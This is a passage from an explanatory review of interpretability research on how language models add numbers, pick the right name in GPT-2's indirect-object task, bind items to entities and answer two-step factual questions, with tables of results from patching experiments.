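Two other studies describe addition in language models as a combination of estimating the answer's size and calculating its ending exactly. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on sums of numbers up to 260. It then answered 99.7% of unseen questions correctly.

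The researchers used Fourier analysis to split the curve of logits across all possible answers into waves. Waves with long periods favoured numbers of about the right size, and waves with short periods, mainly 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, favoured numbers with the right remainder when divided by the period. The researchers then removed each kind of wave from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLPs or both. The table gives the model's accuracy after each removal.

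| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short periods | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without long waves in the MLPs, the model still got the last digit right but was often off by 10, 50 or 100. Without short waves in the attention layers, it came within 6 of the answer but got the last digit wrong.

Zhou and colleagues traced this ability to the vectors that models learn for numbers during pretraining. GPT-2 small reached 54% accuracy when trained only on addition from random weights, and 100% when its number vectors were instead pretrained and kept fixed.

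Nikankin and colleagues objected that this study examined a model trained specifically on arithmetic, and that the model's periodic features are only one part of a more complex mechanism. The first objection applies less to GPT-J and Phi-2, which Zhou and colleagues tested with just four worked examples in the prompt. Both models showed similar periodic features, and 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers and 73% of Phi-2's were off by a multiple of 10.

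Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar division in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced its MLPs with a transcoder and drew an attribution graph, a map of which features influence each other on a particular prompt. For 36 + 59, one path combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" to give "the sum is near 92". Another combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to give "the sum ends in 5", and the two results together give 95.

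Both paths rely on something like a lookup table, and neither would be enough by itself, but together they can give the exact answer. Numbers that end in 5 are 10 apart, so if the estimate is off by less than 5, the closest number ending in 5 is the right answer. Here the estimate is off by 3. Whether the model has an algorithm for two-digit sums therefore depends on whether its estimates are off by less than 5 across the whole range, which a graph for a single sum can't show.

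When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1, but they found no such process in the graph. They also say they gained satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are cases where the method succeeded.

### Units, tens and hundreds

The school method treats each digit position separately, and some evidence suggests that models do too. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons whose activity depended on the units, the tens or the hundreds of the two numbers being added. They then copied one group's activity from one sum into another. For example, copying the units group's activity from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 changed the model's answer from 578 to 573.

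In Llama 3 8B, swaps of this kind produced exactly the predicted number 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The rates in Llama 3 70B were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. So the groups have distinct effects, but most swaps in the larger model failed to produce the predicted answer. The groups are also large, with about 60% of the MLP neurons in an average layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with the roughly 200 neurons per layer that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

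The main experiments used only sums without carrying, for which the school method amounts to a separate lookup for each digit position. In a sum with a carry, such as 347 + 235, the units digits also affect the tens digit of the answer. Baeumel and colleagues concluded from a further experiment on Llama 3 8B that sums with carries use the same mechanisms. Completely independent digit circuits couldn't solve these sums correctly, so some information must pass between positions.

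All three Llama and OLMo models in that study read a three-digit number as one token. Gemma 2 9B reads each digit separately, and Nikankin and colleagues had warned that their conclusions might not hold for such models. Baeumel and colleagues found similar digit-specific pathways in Gemma, so the separation doesn't depend on how a model reads numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that a model like Gemma needs an extra step to assemble the digits into a number, which their account doesn't cover.

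### Do the accounts conflict?

The rotation account describes how a model represents numbers, and the heuristics account describes when single neurons fire, so both can be true of the same computation. Suppose a neuron reads the circle with period 10 and responds to cos(2π(n − 5)/10), where n is the sum. It fires most strongly when n ends in 5, so a researcher who plotted its activity would label it a last-digit rule. A neuron that reads a circle with a long period would look like a range rule.

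Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found neurons much like this in Llama-3.1-8B, the model that the rotation account had fitted least well. The 28 neurons they identified make up about 0.2% of the MLP at layer 18. They form separate clusters, each of which computes the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. Each neuron fires periodically and writes to the circle with the same period. The individual neurons resemble the remainder rules, and together they calculate positions on a set of circles.

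This makes the "bag" much more orderly than a collection of unrelated rules, but it doesn't explain everything in the bag. One neuron that Nikankin and colleagues describe fires when the result of a subtraction is a multiple of 8, and the helix has no period of 8. Nobody has shown what share of their 3,200 neurons per operation reads a periodic code.

Finding circles in a model's representations of numbers does not establish that the model adds by rotation. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models with similar representations of numbers can differ fundamentally in the functions they learned. In models trained on addition from scratch, whether periodic structure appeared depended on the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens.

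The two original studies also covered different ranges of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers up to 99, partly because GPT-J appears to represent three-digit numbers in a different space. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300, a range in which GPT-J answered only 23% of additions correctly, although the prompts also differed. If GPT-J has a rotation algorithm, it may work for little more than two-digit addition. These computations are more organised than the phrase "many unrelated rules" suggests, but researchers haven't yet shown that one procedure accounts for a model's answers, even for two-digit addition.

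### Months, word problems and code

A model should be able to use a general addition mechanism for additions that look different. Feucht and colleagues tested this with questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama-3.1-8B uses its ordinary decimal mechanism to add 6 and 8, then converts the result, 14, to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle of twelve and could have moved six places around that circle.

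The researchers confirmed this by patching in both directions. Copying the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying them from the August question into an unrelated sum made it answer "14", or sometimes "114". Across all patches from month questions to sums, the model gave one of the two predicted numbers more than 60% of the time and never answered with a month.

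Patching also helped locate some errors. Llama-3.1-8B often failed on questions such as "twenty months after October". In 63% of patches from questions it had answered wrongly, the model had computed the right sum (30 in this example) but converted it to the wrong month.

The model used the same 28 neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. The researchers could also change its answers to the calendar and clock questions by moving its activations around circles they had found using plain sums. But they had to amplify these changes tenfold, which suggests that other parts of the computation counteracted them.

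Lindsey and colleagues found an even less obvious case of reuse in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in academic citations. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and the model could find that year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead of 1995.

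In July 2026, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita asked the same question about the bag-of-heuristics account in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* They gave three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. For each form, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by importance, then took those that ranked highly in all three. When they ablated the other neurons in those layers, the shared neurons were enough to recover nearly all of the models' performance on addition and subtraction. Removing the shared neurons badly damaged that performance.

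They then looked at calculations that a model got right in one form and wrong in another. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of errors in addition and subtraction, using about 50 neurons per layer. For multiplication, it corrected 80–85%. Copying the activity of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

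The types of rule the neurons matched varied more across the three forms than the neurons' importance did. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B matched exactly the same types in all three forms, although the types usually overlapped. The figure was 53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication. Some of this variation may come from the matching method, since a neuron can fit several rules and pass the 60% threshold for one form but narrowly miss it for another.

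Naganna and colleagues conclude that errors in one form arise from the wrong activity in a shared circuit, not from the use of a different circuit. The transfer experiment supports the existence of a shared circuit better than it explains the errors. The copied activity came from a run on the same numbers that had already reached the right answer, so it may have carried the answer across. The researchers also left the attention heads and early layers intact. A word problem could still fail because those earlier parts picked out the wrong numbers or operation before the shared neurons acted.

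## How does GPT-2 work out which name comes next?

In the best-studied example of a language model picking the right item out of a sentence, GPT-2 small has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with Mary rather than John. Wang and colleagues tested it on 100,000 sentences of this kind, and it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

They summed up its method as a three-step algorithm: find all the names so far, remove any that occurs more than once (John), and output the one that remains (Mary). They claimed that 26 attention heads of seven types carry out these steps. The table lists them roughly in the order information passes through them, with layers numbered from 0 to 11.

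| Type of head | Number | Layers | What it does in the John and Mary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | 2, 4 | Copies "John" to the position of the next word, "and" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | 0, 3 | Attends from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 4 | 5, 6 | Attends from the second "John" to "and", the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | 7, 8 | Copies information from the second "John" to the final "to", where it steers later heads away from John |
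| Name mover | 3 | 9, 10 | Attends from "to" to "Mary" and raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 10, 11 | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 9–11 | Takes over if the name movers are missing |

### From the answer back to the names

The researchers worked backwards from the answer, using path patching with activations from sentences that contained three unrelated names to find the heads that contributed most directly to the model's preference for Mary over John. These heads, called name movers, placed 59% of their attention on the right name. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

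The name movers copy a name, but the S-inhibition heads determine which one. When the researchers patched the connections from the S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads mostly attend to the second "John", so the information that the name is a repeat must already be present at that position.

GPT-2 detects the repeated "John" with two kinds of attention heads. Duplicate token heads attend directly from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads normally raise the logit of "B" if "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again. Here they attend to "and", the word after the first "John", but the circuit uses their output to mark the position of that "John". Wang and colleagues didn't work out how this conversion happens.

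The negative name movers make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues suggest that they may keep the model from being very confident when it is wrong. The researchers discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying.

### Position and identity

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from John by passing on either the name to avoid ("John") or the position to avoid (the first of the two names). To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' output with their output on altered sentences.

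For example, in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is still the repeated name but now comes second. Patching the S-inhibition heads' output from this sentence into the original prompt would change nothing if the heads passed on only the name. If they passed on only the position, the name movers would avoid the second name, which is Mary in the original prompt, and the model would answer "John". After the patch, the model switched to "John", favouring it by an average of 0.99 logits. The table gives the average logit difference for each combination of signals, with positive values favouring the correct name.

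| Identity signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The effects of the two signals roughly add up:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity

Here position is 1 if the signal is original and −1 if it is reversed. Identity is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as identity. The heads mostly rule out one of two places in the opening clause, although the second step of the algorithm is worded as removing a name.

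Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that a single direction in the residual stream carries much of the position signal. Patching along it made GPT-2 choose the wrong name 75% of the time. They also showed that searching for such directions can mislead. With the same method, they found a direction in layer 8's MLP. Patching along this direction reduced the right name's lead by 47%, even though replacing the MLP's entire activation slightly increased it. The patch had activated a pathway that is normally dormant.

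Wang and colleagues expected the position signal to reflect the distance between the two mentions of the repeated name. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found a simpler cue. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's output into features, only a few of which are active at a time. The features that mattered for this signal fired on a repeated name that had previously appeared just before or just after the word "and".

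They confirmed this with two patching experiments that didn't involve the autoencoder. Both replaced the output of the attention layers that contain the main induction heads, at the second mention of the repeated name. In the first, the replacement came from sentences with different names and extra text at the start and between the two mentions, but with the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, measured against a baseline in which the researchers set this output to zero. In the second, the replacement came from sentences that differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", and the model kept 43%.

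The position signal therefore depends heavily on a local cue. Every sentence in Wang and colleagues' templates joins its two names with "and", so the cue always works there, but it is missing from sentences such as "John met Mary at the store". The cue is a heuristic in this report's terms, although the 43% that survived shows that the model also uses other information.

### Gaps in the original circuit

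Wang and colleagues reported several gaps in their circuit. Besides faithfulness, they tested completeness. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have similar effects. It did when they removed random sets of heads or all the heads of one type. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some for which the circuit's and the model's logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, or 87% of the full model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads of several types, and the researchers couldn't explain what the circuit was missing.

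A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was more faithful to the full model, despite being less complete. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, whereas the 26-head circuit's fell short by 0.46.

The experiments also left the MLPs in place. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them together reversed the model's preference, to −1.1, so the heads can't do the task alone. The three-step description leaves out what the MLPs contribute.

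### Prompts in which both names repeat

If GPT-2 removes repeated names, it should do worse when both names repeat. Wang and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to". The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The extra sentence alone didn't cause the drop, because the logit difference rose slightly, to 3.64, when that sentence mentioned John instead of Mary.

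The circuit analysis therefore predicted a real weakness, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found it without the circuit. However, GPT-2 still chose the right name about three times out of four, even though the algorithm has no name to output for these sentences.

Nainani and colleagues (2024) examined this mismatch by testing both the full model and the isolated circuit. They used two variants of the task, named after the indirect object (IO), which is Mary in the running example. Mary appears twice in DoubleIO prompts and three times in TripleIO prompts, and John appears twice in both. The table gives the average logit differences.

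| Prompts | Full model | Isolated circuit | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 128% |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 258% |

The full model still favoured Mary, but less strongly with each extra mention of her name. At a logit difference of 1.23, "Mary" is about 3.4 times as probable as "John", compared with about 32 times on the original prompts. The isolated circuit's preference for Mary hardly weakened. It did better than the full model on both variants, even though its algorithm should have failed on these prompts.

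### Why the circuit beat the model

Wang and colleagues defined the circuit as a set of attention heads at particular token positions. The heads that detect duplicates belong to it only at the second mention of the subject, labelled S2. To isolate the circuit, researchers ablate everything else, including the same heads at other positions.

The ablation makes little difference on the original prompts, because John is the only name that repeats. In a DoubleIO prompt, the duplicate-detecting heads would normally respond to the second "Mary" as well. The ablation removes that signal, so the circuit detects only the repeated "John". The S-inhibition heads then steer the name movers away from John, and the circuit outputs "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking.

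The test thus gives away the answer, because the researchers have to know which name is the subject to decide which position to leave intact, and knowing the subject tells them which name should come next. S2 hacking also explains why extra mentions of Mary barely affect the circuit, since the ablation hides them.

The full model has no such help. Wang and colleagues had noticed that when a sentence repeats both names, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John".

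*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* gives independent evidence that the score depends on how the test handles token positions. Even on ordinary prompts, the IOI circuit consistently scored higher when the test distinguished between positions than when it didn't. The scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt, so a circuit that matched the model on average failed to match it on many individual sentences.

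S2 hacking depends on ablation, so it can't explain why the full model, where nothing is ablated, still gets the variants right. Something in GPT-2 must give the repeated John more weight than the repeated Mary. GPT-2 may output whichever name isn't the subject of the last clause, a rule that works on every variant. But that rule doesn't predict that the model's preference for Mary would shrink as Mary appears more often.

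The pattern looks more like competing evidence. Repeating Mary lowers the model's preference for Mary, repeating John again raises it slightly, and the model usually still favors the correct name. This would fit with S-inhibition heads that pass on signals about both names, but the logit differences alone can't establish that. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) addresses whether the circuit also accounts for the model's wrong answers.

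### How much of the circuit carried over

Nainani and colleagues also searched for the circuit again on each variant, and both times recovered every component of the original circuit. The overlap in connections was 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO. So the model still used the original components when the prompt changed, but it no longer followed the three-step algorithm. The isolated circuit's high scores on the variants were partly an artefact of the ablation.

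Nainani and colleagues interpret their results more favourably. They conclude that circuits may be more flexible and general than researchers had recognised, because the GPT-2 circuit reuses all its components on prompts where its algorithm should fail, with only some added connections.

S2 hacking inflates the circuit's scores on the variants, so they are poor support for this view. The overlap in heads is better support, because the new searches should have found different heads if GPT-2 switched to a separate mechanism whenever Mary was repeated. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) also provides some evidence of generality across models. It reports that a small part of the activation space controls this task in GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5.

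But the same heads can contribute to different computations. Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the attention heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles. One of the backup name movers, head 2 in layer 10, also helps the model copy digits and complete web addresses. Wang and colleagues found that most of the name movers, including the backup and negative ones, also respond to repeated sequences of random tokens. We would expect heads with such broad uses to reappear when a prompt gains one or two sentences about the same people. A high overlap would mean more if Nainani and colleagues' variants had differed more from the original prompts.

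Even within the original task, the same heads can carry different information. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) compares a prompt that begins "When John and Mary" with one that begins "When Mary and John". John is the repeated name in both, so the answer is "Mary" in both. The same heads were important for both prompts, but the features passing through them were completely different.

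In the first prompt, Mary comes right after "and". The second "John" activates a feature associated with "and", because "and" followed the first "John", and this feature leads later heads to the name after "and". In the second prompt, Mary comes before "and", so choosing the name after "and" would give John. GPT-2 instead relies on a feature that marks Mary as a likely main topic of the text.

This comparison covers only two sentences, and the paper warns that its analysis may not generalise to other inputs. However, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) also found that GPT-2's circuits for this task depend strongly on the order of the names, with different signals reaching the same heads. The three-step algorithm treats both orders the same.

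## How do language models retrieve which item belongs to which name?

In "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C ...", the next word should be "key". To predict it, a model has to link each item to its box, then retrieve the item linked to box D. Researchers call this entity binding. The model can't find the answer by ruling out a repeated name, as GPT-2 does with John and Mary.

Several studies between 2023 and 2025 concluded that models work out which clause the question is about (here the first) and fetch the item stored at that position, rather than using the more obvious method of looking for the clause that mentions box D and returning its item.

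### Finding the item by its position

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that a model marks an item and the box that holds it with matching vectors. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) found that this marking depends heavily on order. In Llama 2 7B, the representations of seven boxes lay along one direction in the order the boxes were mentioned.

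The researchers then shifted the first box along that direction. In one list, the boxes held coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, in that order. After one step the model answered "stone" instead of "coffee", and after two steps "map". The third step should have given "coat" but gave "map" again, and the last three steps gave the expected items.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) found a circuit of 72 attention heads for the same kind of task in Llama-7B. With seven boxes, the full model and the isolated circuit each answered 66% of questions correctly, against 14% by chance. To learn what the heads carry, they patched them between prompts that had no boxes or items in common. When the second prompt asked about its third box, patching in the heads that carry position made the model name the third item in the first prompt.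 In two of the circuit's four groups, about 70% of the heads carried position.

To retrieve the item that belongs to a character, Llama-3-70B-Instruct first represents where in the story to look, and only in later layers represents the item itself. The clearest evidence is in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), which used stories where two characters each fill a container with a drink. The correct answer for the first story was "coffee", the second drink mentioned. A second story reversed the order of the characters and used new drinks, so its answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. The researchers then copied activations from the end of the second prompt into the model's run on the first. When they did this at layers between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the first story and the wrong answer for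 both. From layer 56 on, the same patch made it answer "tea".

This kind of position works for any names. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, measured how a model's internal state changes when a question switches from the first fact in a list to the second, and averaged the change over many lists. Adding this average to a question about a new list should make the model answer with that list's second fact. In tests of every possible switch between facts in four-fact lists, Qwen2.5-7B gave the predicted answer 84% of the time, Gemma-3-4B 54% and Llama-3.1-8B 36%. Random changes of the same size almost never produced the predicted answer.

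Zhou also showed that the position refers to the order of facts rather than the order of names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. For lists like this, changes based on the order of facts gave the predicted answer 65% of the time in Qwen, and changes based on the order of names never did.

### Two more mechanisms

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists and found that models combine three mechanisms:

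- The positional mechanism returns the item from the clause at the queried position.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the queried name and returns the item bound to it.
- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer that starts at the item and leads back to it.

The reflexive mechanism is needed because models process text from left to right. In "Tim loves tea. Who loves tea?", the model processes "Tim" before it reaches "tea", so it can't store "tea" alongside "Tim" for a later search to match. Instead, the model passes a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea", then to "tea" in the question, and then to the end of the prompt, where it uses the pointer to retrieve "Tim".

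On an ordinary prompt all three mechanisms give the same answer. To separate them, the researchers built pairs of prompts like this one:

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Clause 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Clause 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Clause 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

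They ran the second prompt, saved the residual stream at its last token just before the model fetches the answer, and patched it into the first prompt. The model should then answer "jam" if the patch carries "second clause", "ale" if it carries "Ann" (who loves ale in the first prompt), and "pie" if it carries a pointer to "pie". If the patch has no effect, the model will still answer "tea".

"Pie" is also the answer to the second prompt, so the patch might have carried the answer itself rather than a pointer. To test this, the researchers replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which the first prompt doesn't contain. If the patch had carried the answer, the model would have answered "cod", but it didn't. It did answer "cod" when they patched one layer later.

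### Results along the list

With 20 clauses, Gemma 2 2B followed the positional mechanism almost exclusively when the patched position was the first or last clause. For middle clauses, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's answers. Many of the other answers matched none of the three predictions but clustered around the patched position, because the model located that position only roughly and picked a neighbouring item.

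The lexical and reflexive mechanisms had the most influence in the middle of the list. Models relied mainly on the lexical mechanism if the requested item came last in its clause and on the reflexive mechanism if it came first. Both contributed if the item came between two other entities, like the kind of music in "John performed rock music on the piano".

Zhou offers a geometric explanation for why models are worse at retrieving items from the middle of a list. In lists of up to eight facts, the representations of later positions are closer together. The further a position's representation was from its nearest neighbour, the more reliably a change to the model's state could select that position.

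### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the mixture in a formula for the score of the item in clause i. Let p, l and r be the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) × [i = l] + w_ref(r) × [i = r]

N is a bell curve centred on clause p. Its width, σ, depends on p, so the curve can be narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. Each square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The positional mechanism therefore raises the scores of several neighbouring items, while each of the other mechanisms raises the score of only one.

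The researchers patched Gemma 2 2B with every combination of p, l and r in a 20-clause list, which gave 8,000 average probability distributions over the items. They fitted the formula to 70% of these and tested it on part of the rest. The table shows the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the formula's predictions and the model's distributions for items at different positions in a three-part clause.

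| Version of the formula | Item first | Item second | Item third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, as one exact clause | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every item | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

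The exact positional account, which the researchers call the prevailing view, did worse than giving every item the same probability. It puts all its probability on one item, so its score drops sharply whenever the patched model answers with a neighbouring item. Allowing the position to be imprecise recovers much, but not all, of the loss.

The fit is impressive, but the formula has 44 adjustable parameters for a list of this length, mostly separate lexical and reflexive weights for each clause. It also only adds the three signals, although the researchers observed some interaction between them. For instance, the lexical signal grew stronger when it pointed near the positional one and weaker when it pointed near the reflexive one. Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results, with scores of 0.92 to 0.95.

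### Why short lists hid the mixture

The positional mechanism works best for the first and last clauses in a list, and a list of two or three clauses has at most one clause in between. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the length from 3 to 20 clauses, the mechanism became less effective in the middle as the list grew. Padding the shorter lists with filler sentences to the length of the longest changed little, so the number of items mattered more than the amount of text.

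The choice of prompts also favoured the positional mechanism. In the 2024 patching test by Prakash and colleagues, none of the second prompt's boxes or items appeared in the first, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms had no target to match. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues later removed these targets on purpose, the model relied on position alone.

The drinks experiment was a fairer test because its two stories shared their characters. A dominant lexical mechanism would have kept the answer at "coffee", so the answer "beer" is good evidence that position dominates in a list of two. The repeated "map" in the seven-box list may have been an early sign that retrieval by position is less reliable in the middle of a list, although Dai and colleagues attributed such errors to the size of the steps.

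### Longer texts and other models

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine models on two tasks, and two of the models on ten tasks. Varying the wording of each clause made little difference.

They also put filler sentences between the clauses, up to a total of about 10,000 tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the mixture changed little at first, but with more filler the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal became more diffuse. At the greatest length, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first clause. The researchers suggest that this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

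All nine models use the standard form of RoPE, a method that gives every attention layer information about the distance between tokens. Some newer designs vary this information between layers or omit it from some of them. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the patching test on 22 models. The positional mechanism had the largest share of patched answers in all 13 standard models and in none of the nine newer designs. The table gives the percentage of patched answers that followed each of the three mechanisms in four of the models.

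| Model | Design | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | None of these | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Standard | 46.0 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard | 24.1 | 23.1 | 17.4 | 27.4 | 8.0 |
| Command R7B | Newer | 21.8 | 23.8 | 17.5 | 30.8 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Newer | 21.2 | 26.9 | 29.3 | 15.0 | 7.6 |

The difference is one of degree, since Llama 3.1 8B and Command R7B have nearly the same mixture. The positional shares may also be too low, because an answer one clause away from the patched position counts as "none of these".

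Small models that differed only in their attention layers provide stronger evidence that the design matters. Restricting distance information to layers that attend to only 128 nearby tokens cut the positional share from 17.6% to 10.0% and raised the lexical share from 56.6% to 68.6%. The model with this restriction was much better than the standard model at retrieving several values at once from a long text (81% against 35%). But it was worse at picking one of four keys when the keys shared two of their four words (57% against 85%).

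Enouen and Galhotra attribute this trade-off to the shift towards lexical retrieval. A third model complicates that explanation, because its score on the similar keys fell to 75% even though its mixture stayed close to the standard model's. This model had the same restricted view in half its layers but kept distance information in all of them.

### A compound algorithm or a bag of heuristics?

Each of the three mechanisms applies to any name, unlike the neurons in GPT-2's year circuit, which respond to particular ranges of years. The positional and reflexive mechanisms, if carried out exactly, would each solve the task for lists without repeated names, and the lexical one would do so whenever the item follows the name. In practice none is reliable alone, mainly because the positional signal blurs and the lexical mechanism can't use a name that the model hadn't yet read when it reached the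 item.

The three mechanisms together can still amount to an algorithm. On an ordinary prompt, p, l and r are the same clause. The formula then gives that clause's item the peak of the bell curve and both other contributions, so it scores highest as long as the weights are positive. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested part of this in Gemma 2 2B by making the positional mechanism agree with one of the others, and the model consistently chose the item they pointed to.

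"Compound algorithm" therefore describes the mixture better than "bag of heuristics", but only for lists of at most 20 clauses with no repeated names or items. If Ann loved both ale and pie, her name would no longer identify a single clause. The researchers also fitted the formula to averages, so it doesn't explain why a model gets a particular question wrong.

Lists in which items move between boxes also fall outside this domain. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao et al., 2026) reports that models gather the relevant information at the last token, once the question is clear, rather than updating a record of the boxes' contents as they read. To handle an item's removal, they rely on a "global suppression tag". This mechanism is fragile, and the researchers used it to predict several kinds of failure, which they then found in the models' answers. Cancelling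 the tag fixed part of the problem.

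## Do language models compute the middle step of a two-step question?

In the experiments with boxes and drinks, every fact the model needed was in the prompt. Other questions require a model to combine two facts from its training. To give the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear*, for example, it could recall that Martin Scorsese directed the film, then that Scorsese was born in 1942. Researchers write such a task as

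y = g(f(x))

Here x is the film, f maps a film to its director, g maps a person to their birth year, and y is the answer. The unstated middle item, f(x), is called the bridge entity.

A model can answer correctly without using the bridge entity. If "Cape Fear" and "1942" often appeared together in its training text, it may have learned to link them directly, as it would a single fact. It may also guess a common answer. The United States has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than any other country, so a model that always names it will sometimes be right about who hosted the Games in the year an actor was born. A name in the question can also contain the answer. For example, the company that makes the Toyota Alphard has its headquarters in a city called Toyota. A model may use both a shortcut like these and the two steps to produce a single answer.

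### Looking for the bridge entity

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for the bridge entity inside Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder, and tested each step separately. For the first step, they checked whether mentioning this song made Stevie Wonder's name more prominent in the model's internal state than mentioning another song did. For the second, they altered the internal state to make the name more prominent and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gives when the prompt names Stevie Wonder directly.

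For some kinds of question, more than 80% of prompts showed signs of both steps. On average, though, the evidence was strong only for the first step, and larger models did better only on that step. The second test compared the model's answers with each other rather than with the correct answers, so a model could pass it with wrong answers.

In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues examined where in the network each step happens. They copied internal vectors into a separate prompt that makes the model describe what each one represents. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the bridge entity, John Lennon, appeared in fairly early layers at the word "Imagine". The model resolved the second step in later layers, at the end of the prompt.

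This order suggests why a model might answer incorrectly even though it stores both facts. It can look up Lennon's spouse only after it has identified Lennon, and by then the computation may have passed the layers that hold the second fact. The researchers tested this idea with back-patching. They saved a vector from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier layer in the same position, and let the model continue. The vector came from the model's own run on the same question, so the patch made a later result available to earlier layers without adding outside information.

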